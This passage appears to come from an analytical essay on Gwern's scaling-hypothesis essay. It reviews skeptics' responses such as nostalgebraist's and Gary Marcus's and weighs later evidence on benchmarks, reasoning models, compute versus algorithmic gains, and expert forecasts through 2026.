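| PaLM | 2022 | 540 billion | Few-shot | 85.1% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | Undisclosed | Few-shot | 87.5% |
| People | 2019 | – | – | 94.0% |

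In 2022, Google's ST-MoE reached human-level performance on WinoGrande after fine-tuning, with less than a thirtieth of the parameters Gwern had allowed for. It also uses only some of its parameters on any given word, so its effective size was even smaller. But the graphs Gwern was reading showed few-shot scores, which rose more slowly, and GPT-4 still scored more than six points below people. Leading laboratories then largely moved on to harder tests. Gwern was right that models would reach human level on WinoGrande and overestimated the size required, but ST-MoE did so with fine-tuning, the older method that GPT-3 was supposed to make unnecessary.

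### A disappointing paper

In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern used the title of nostalgebraist's post as shorthand for the early scoffing at GPT-3. The choice is odd because nostalgebraist was an enthusiastic user of GPT-2 who had built a Tumblr bot on it, and who complained partly that OpenAI had chosen such dull ways to show what GPT-3 could do.

nostalgebraist called GPT-3 "just a bigger GPT-2". GPT-2 had shown how much size could achieve when few people knew it, but several groups had since built larger models, so another increase taught the field little. The post also questioned whether few-shot learning was really learning. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, GPT-3 did better with one example than with none, but after that the line was nearly flat. For arithmetic, OpenAI put 50 solved problems into the prompt. Anyone able to add would know what was wanted long before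 the fiftieth, so the examples seemed a poor way to find out what the model was learning from them.

The comments on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI, addressed the disagreement about scale more directly. nostalgebraist argued that on many individual tasks GPT-3's few-shot scores had mostly leveled off by 175 billion parameters, well short of what fine-tuned models achieved. (WinoGrande was one exception, with a more encouraging trend.) A commenter called dxu replied that other tasks showed sudden jumps after a flat stretch, so a flat line might come just before a jump. On a set of yes-or-no questions called BoolQ, for instance, scores barely moved between 2.6 and 13 billion parameters and then rose sharply. nostalgebraist looked at the graphs again and saw only noise.

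Each graph had too few models to support either reading firmly. But another comment reported that someone had closed half the gap on one of the flat tasks just by writing a better prompt, so at least part of that plateau came from OpenAI's prompt.

dxu also asked what nostalgebraist would have predicted for a model of this size. It is nearly the question that Gwern puts to skeptics in "Critiquing the Critics". nostalgebraist answered that existing trends would have continued, with fine-tuning still well ahead, which is roughly what happened. The answer came after the results were out, so it can't count for much as a forecast.

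Gwern was much ruder. Gwern's first comment likened nostalgebraist to "Reviewer #3", the proverbial peer reviewer who is never satisfied. When nostalgebraist asked what Gwern thought the paper's main significance was, Gwern called the question feigned ignorance and "extreme bad faith". Readers voted the reply down so far that the site now hides it by default, and one called it "extremely antagonistic, uncharitable, and uncalled for." nostalgebraist said the question had been sincere and ended the conversation. In the section, Gwern complains that nobody can ask the experts what would change their minds, but when a skeptic asked what the other side saw in the evidence, Gwern accused the skeptic of bad faith.

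Scott Alexander's June 2020 post brought the disagreement to a much wider audience. He said he was no expert and presented the matter as a set of open questions.

In a later review of the original post, nostalgebraist thought that most of it had held up but withdrew several points, including the line that the paper was about the least interesting of its kind imaginable in 2020. nostalgebraist also admitted assuming that nobody would use few-shot prompting in practice and being "blindsided" when OpenAI released a product based on it. This is the kind of public correction that Gwern says experts seldom make.

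The same blogger, signing as nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, also gave the clearest account of where a careful skeptic parts company with Gwern. It breaks the argument for scaling into four steps:

1. Loss will keep falling as developers add computing power and data.
2. It could fall all the way to the level at which only true randomness remains.
3. A model that good at predicting text would have a large share of all human abilities.
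4. Models become smarter fast enough, as the loss falls, for this to matter soon.

nost accepted the first three and rejected the fourth. If the abilities that matter lie in the last tiny sliver of loss, a developer might need 100 more tenfold increases in scale to reach them, and the first three steps would have no practical importance.

Gwern's evidence for the fourth step was that GPT-3 was clearly smarter than GPT-2. nost doubted that anyone had measured this properly. A mouse in a maze will show what it can do because it wants the food at the end, but a prompt gives a language model no such incentive to produce its best answer. Fine-tuning does, and a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller than GPT-3, did about as well on most of the tasks where OpenAI compared them. Either GPT-3 had abilities that its few-shot scores didn't show, or the extra size had added very little. nost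 expected larger models to be "highly impactful, but banal", more dependable than GPT-3 but not smart in any new way.

This is a reasoned, written prediction, and it doesn't fit Gwern's portrait of the skeptic at all. Yet nost shared part of Gwern's annoyance, complaining that many of the people who weren't worried by GPT-3 had shrugged at a sudden leap in what machines could do.

### The argument about tone

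Those reactions were to GPT-3 or to the technical argument for scaling. Few people reacted to "Critiquing the Critics" in particular. The fullest reaction comes from another LessWrong thread, an argument about how polite commenters should be. Gwern had said there that none of Gwern's valuable writing, including *The Scaling Hypothesis*, would exist if Gwern had "cared too much about 'vibes'" or about how readers felt. Many readers had felt bad, and Gwern thought they should have, and claimed to feel bad about the essay regularly too.

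One participant reread the essay and found it deliberately offensive in places. They called the ending "probably the most offensive", especially starting with the question of what to think about the experts. They objected that Gwern attributes the skeptics' views to biases and a wish to send the right social signals, and doesn't allow that the skeptics might disagree for rational reasons.

The objection holds for the essay's closing pages. Gwern gives his reasons for believing in scaling earlier, and the ending attributes the experts' error almost entirely to their character and concern for reputation. Marcus, Chollet and nostalgebraist all had arguments that this explanation does not address.

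Even so, the reader wouldn't have wanted the essay toned down. Gwern had put great effort into it and was writing for many people who hadn't made up their minds, rather than replying to a particular skeptic, and the rudeness served a purpose for those undecided readers. The reader also noticed that Gwern's defense wasn't quite consistent, because a writer who offends on purpose is thinking about how readers will feel. Gwern had called the offensive parts some of the most effective. The reader partly agreed, but the sentence they had remembered most since first reading the essay came from an earlier passage, about OpenAI betting on a truth that its rivals didn't believe.

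Marcus seems never to have answered the footnote in print.

### Influence

The essay became a standard statement of the case for scaling. When nost set out the enthusiasts' argument in 2021, he credited it to Gwern and one other person, and quoted at length from the essay's discussion of text prediction. The essay also made Gwern's reputation. The introduction to an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes Gwern as one of the first people to see the scaling of language models coming. Gwern reports receiving a six-figure sum in donations in the few years after making an appeal at the end of the interview, and moving to the San Francisco Bay Area sooner as a result.

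None of this can be traced to the attack on the critics, and it is hard to show that the essay changed what any laboratory did. OpenAI had bet on scaling before Gwern wrote about GPT-3. In May 2022 Gwern still described scaling as a minority view to which many researchers were "extremely hostile". In a later note in the same piece, Gwern wrote that the launch of ChatGPT had finally panicked the big companies into action.

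## How the judgments fared after 2020

### The walls of 2022, 2024 and 2025

Gwern had complained in 2020 that experts forecast failure without making predictions anyone could check. Gary Marcus came closer to making one in March 2022, in a *Nautilus* essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He argued that scaling laws, unlike laws of physics, only summarize past measurements and could stop holding. He added that the measures that improved with scale didn't capture comprehension or truthfulness. He thought the field might already be near diminishing returns.

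Marcus soon explained the title more narrowly. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, a blog post from June 2022, he described the wall as whatever fails to improve as models grow. He pointed to BIG-bench, a large collection of tests whose 442 authors had concluded that progress on some abilities "will require new approaches, rather than scale alone." By this definition, there can be a wall even while models improve quickly at almost everything else. That position is defensible, but it is weaker than the title implied.

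GPT-4 came out a year after the essay. In *Why Deep Learning Hasn't Hit a Wall*, Lovely (2026) counts two later occasions when the press announced that deep learning had hit a wall, in late 2024, when reports said larger models were bringing smaller gains, and in August 2025, when GPT-5 disappointed many people. Lovely argues that each method's contribution grows slowly, then quickly, then levels off, but overall progress continues because researchers usually have another method on the rise by then.

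The late-2024 reports had a real basis. By then developers trained models in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, as GPT-3 did. In reinforcement learning, it gets a reward for reaching a correct result, such as the answer to a math problem. OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, was the first of the "reasoning models", which get a lot of reinforcement learning and write out their reasoning at length before they answer.

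Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, separates the effects of the two stages. Jared Kaplan led OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. He compares each model's loss after pretraining with its score on an index that combines many benchmarks. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports these figures for OpenAI's models:

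| Model | Loss after pretraining | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.88 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.90 | 149 |

GPT-4.5, which had better pretraining than GPT-4o, gained 10 points, while o3 gained 22 with almost no improvement in pretraining. The reports were right that building a better text predictor was no longer the quickest way to improve AI, but the people who concluded that AI was about to stall had overlooked a method that OpenAI had shown two months earlier. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes its own version of the index, found that after September 2024 the best score rose by 14 points per year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

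Gains from pretraining hadn't run out either. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, measured on its own computer code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Anyone judging pretraining in 2024 was therefore doing so during the slower period. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the figures as confirmation of his title, but would like to see the losses plotted against training compute. That would be useful, because a fall in loss over time doesn't show that extra compute caused it.

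### Marcus's claims of vindication

In *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, a post from early 2025, Marcus argued that events had borne out his 2022 essay. He wrote that adding data and computing power had not produced general intelligence, and that developers had needed new techniques. There had been "one more huge advance" but no second one. Reasoning models had improved in areas such as coding and math, but without the across-the-board gains of earlier generations, and they still made things up. Marcus conceded that in the essay he hadn't anticipated how well a system like Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for researching and writing reports, might work.

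Much of this was reasonable when he wrote it, but the results of the next two years make it hard to argue that progress had nearly stopped. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard math problems, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) introduced a test of expert questions from many disciplines, on which the best model scored 8%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 74.2% on it, with tools. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

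Marcus's latest posts are mostly about money. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), he writes that AI companies all use similar methods, so none can keep a lead, prices fall, and the companies can't make a profit. He accepts that the models may be getting better but doubts that they will improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested in them. Three days later, in *Game over, man?* (2026), he concludes from falling technology shares that the bubble has popped. He may be right about the investments, but a company can lose money on a technology that works, and his argument in these posts no longer depends on deep learning having hit a wall.

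A skeptic could better answer the benchmark results by arguing that high scores on math and short exam questions may be weak evidence of ability at work that nobody can grade automatically. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as it can for short exam questions and, most clearly, for math. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, adds that no scale exists on which one more point always means the same amount of improvement, so both "exponential progress" and "hitting the wall" are harder to establish than their supporters assume.

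The proof of the Riemann hypothesis weakens this answer without refuting it. Memorization can't explain the result, since nobody had a solution to train a model on, but the result is still in math. Outside such fields the evidence is more mixed. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin 2026) describes the findings of a 12-person expert panel from November 2026. The panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years, but thinks it is now running short of good data and costs too much, and finds no sign yet of AI's economic effect in macroeconomic data or company returns. This is a stronger form of the skeptics' old argument about cost. It applies to scaling in particular, since the panel expects progress to continue through smarter algorithms and smaller models.

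### How much of the progress came from scale

The first big correction to the scaling laws came from researchers who believed in scaling. OpenAI's 2020 paper had advised developers to spend most of any extra training compute on more parameters and relatively little on more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind tested this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) by training more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They found that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion. Their results imply about 20 tokens (word fragments) of training text per parameter, whereas GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two.

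To test the result, DeepMind built Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its earlier model Gopher used the same training compute, but had four times as many parameters and about a fifth as much training text. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on a broad test of knowledge, more than seven points above Gopher. Compute still mattered just as much, but parameter count, which Gwern had used for the WinoGrande forecast, turned out to be a poor measure of scale. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, which Gwern wrote soon afterward in May 2022, therefore predicted that parameter counts in ordinary dense models would stop growing at the level of Google's PaLM.

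In a December 2026 post, Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. That threshold is roughly 320 times the 3.1 × 10^23 or so operations used to train GPT-3. In 2020, Gwern had asked what a thousandfold increase might bring. In a LessWrong thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov cautions that the largest Claude models may have used more than 10^26, since Kaplan's claim covers only "most" of them.

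By a rough calculation, better methods account for about two thirds of the gains in the six years after GPT-3, and additional compute for the rest. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. If that rate had held for all six years, efficiency would have improved by a factor of 6^6, or about 47,000, against at most 320 from additional compute. In factors of ten, that is 4.7 from better methods and 2.5 from compute. *My picture of the present in AI* arrives at a similar share for methods, perhaps 60% to 80%. The estimate Gwern used in 2020, with costs halving every 16 months, would have given a factor of only about 23 over the same period. Gwern was right to expect large gains, but underestimated how many of them would come from better methods.

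Some of what counts as "better methods," though, is close to what Gwern meant by scaling. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, while better model designs and training procedures made it only 3.7 times more efficient. Their models were tiny by current standards, which matters because many improvements help little in a small training run and much more in a large one. Davidson (2026) explains this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* For those improvements, nobody can cleanly separate the gain due to the idea from the gain due to scale.

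Compute also matters outside the final training run. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's post, Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments and synthetic data need so much of it. Marcus cites a report that Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models cost $10 billion to develop. By comparison, a single run of 10^26 operations would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars at ordinary chip rental prices.

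Researchers enlarged their networks, but they also changed the data, the training and the way models use computing power when answering, which counts against the strong scaling hypothesis in its simplest form. The weaker view that Gwern attributed to DeepMind hasn't done any better. o1 and its successors learned to plan their working without a separate planning algorithm, when developers applied a general method, training by reward, to much the same kind of network. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, still argues that the newer methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. His view is close to what Gwern believed in 2020, but it leaves more for researchers to do.

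### Tools and symbols

Marcus, by contrast, thinks developers have quietly added the symbolic methods he has long recommended. His main example in 2025 was R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained using a "rule-based reward system" to check some of its answers.

He is right that enlarging pretrained models wasn't enough. In 2022 he put the chance that scaling existing kinds of network would lead to reliable general intelligence at under 20%, when many enthusiasts would have put it much higher. But R1's rules only graded its answers during training. The network did the reasoning, and it worked without the grader afterward, so the rules don't make R1 a symbolic system.

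Tools are a better example for him. Current models run programs and search the web, and the 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam depended partly on them doing so. Yet in mathematics, where symbolic methods ought to be most useful, the models came to need tools less. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with systems that wrote proofs in a formal language for a computer to check. A year later Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold with models that wrote their proofs in ordinary English, and OpenAI's model had no access to tools. Even when these models do use tools, they still seem to be doing the mathematics, as a mathematician with a calculator is.

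### Experts on the record

The research group AI Impacts has asked people who publish at the main AI conferences when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave an even chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2060 in the 2022 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports that the date moved to 2047 in a late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers.

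The field moved its forecast 13 years earlier in little more than a year. But the forecast had hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, although GPT-3 appeared in between. Researchers revised it after ChatGPT, when everybody else did. This is good evidence for Gwern's charge against the experts, and better than anything in the section itself, but it is limited because different people answered each time and the wording matters a lot. When the 2023 survey asked about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the forecast was 2116. The respondents also expected to wait more than a decade for an even chance that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

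In 2022 Scott Alexander objected that Marcus, who has gone on the record more than most skeptics, was inferring too much from GPT-3's mistakes. Alexander guessed that the human brain has the equivalent of 100 trillion parameters, about a thousand times as many as GPT-3, though he called the guess irresponsible. He also noted that GPT-3 reasoned better than GPT-2, and asked why the improvement should stop short of human level. When he put some of Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, the child got 73% right to GPT-3's 63%, and nobody concludes from such a score that a child lacks an essential mental part. Alexander was close to 50-50 on whether scaling would be enough, and mainly disputed that anyone had ruled it out.

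Alexander then published five forecasts with probabilities. He gave a 60% chance that general intelligence would require another paradigm shift, and a 34% chance that it would either require the kind of symbolic system Marcus favors or not descend from GPT-3's kind of deep learning. Marcus replied with 90% for a shift and 80% for symbols, and accepted bets on both. Neither bet can be settled until general intelligence exists.

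Marcus's other wagers vary in quality. He offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that there would be no artificial general intelligence by 2029, and Musk didn't reply. He also promised to post a video admitting his error if GPT-10 were "just like GPT-3", only bigger, and could follow whole novels and films. He will probably never have to, since no developer is going to build a GPT-10 that differs from GPT-3 only in size. His December 2024 bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, is much better. They listed ten tasks, including writing Pulitzer-caliber books and producing large bug-free programs. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000. Marcus isn't risking much, but he has said what would count against him and by when, as Gwern wanted the experts to do.

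The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recently acknowledged a change of mind about how soon superintelligence will arrive. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel writes that earlier in the year it had seemed at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of how fast it advanced in mathematics. Patel is an interviewer, not one of the eminent researchers Gwern criticized, and the new forecast could be wrong too.

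### Gwern's own forecasts

Gwern's forecasts about technology have held up better than those about companies. In 2020, Gwern thought an arms race over large models was unlikely because OpenAI's competitors had the money to copy GPT-3 but lacked conviction, and were "too hidebound" to admit their mistake and try to overtake OpenAI before it was too late. But Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place on Epoch AI's index in March 2025. Anthropic's models also overtook OpenAI's, though this counts somewhat less against the forecast because the company's founders had left OpenAI and included Dario Amodei, one of the believers in scaling Gwern had named. Conviction did matter, but people could take it to another company, and doubters could acquire it once they saw there was money to be made.

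In 2022 Gwern made a similar mistake in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, predicting that the biggest companies would be too frightened of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. In a later note, Gwern calls this "the most important wrong prediction" but sees no reason to feel bad about it, because nobody can foresee an event like the launch of ChatGPT, which surprised even OpenAI. Even if that is right, an expert who failed to foresee GPT-3 could say the same about few-shot learning, which nobody had planned, and Gwern didn't accept that excuse in 2020.

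A reader published a separate evaluation of the 2022 forecasts in October 2024, and Gwern links to it at the top of the piece. In the notes, Gwern counts the forecast about music generation as a success and the one about deep learning spreading to tables of data as largely a success. Gwern leaves open whether the largest image models would become hard to fool, since researchers dropped the question. Some forecasts have no verdict, including two that went badly. Gwern expected "no major progress in self-driving cars" within two years, but by May 2024 Waymo was giving more than 50,000 paid driverless rides a week. Gwern also called China probably overrated in AI, but in early 2025 DeepSeek more or less matched OpenAI's o1.

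The best forecast in the piece is only a suggestion. Gwern expected at least one surprise and wondered whether it might come in math. Language models were getting good at code and at writing out their reasoning, and Gwern thought automated theorem proving might be close to a sudden change. That change came, but it took longer than the two years the piece covered.
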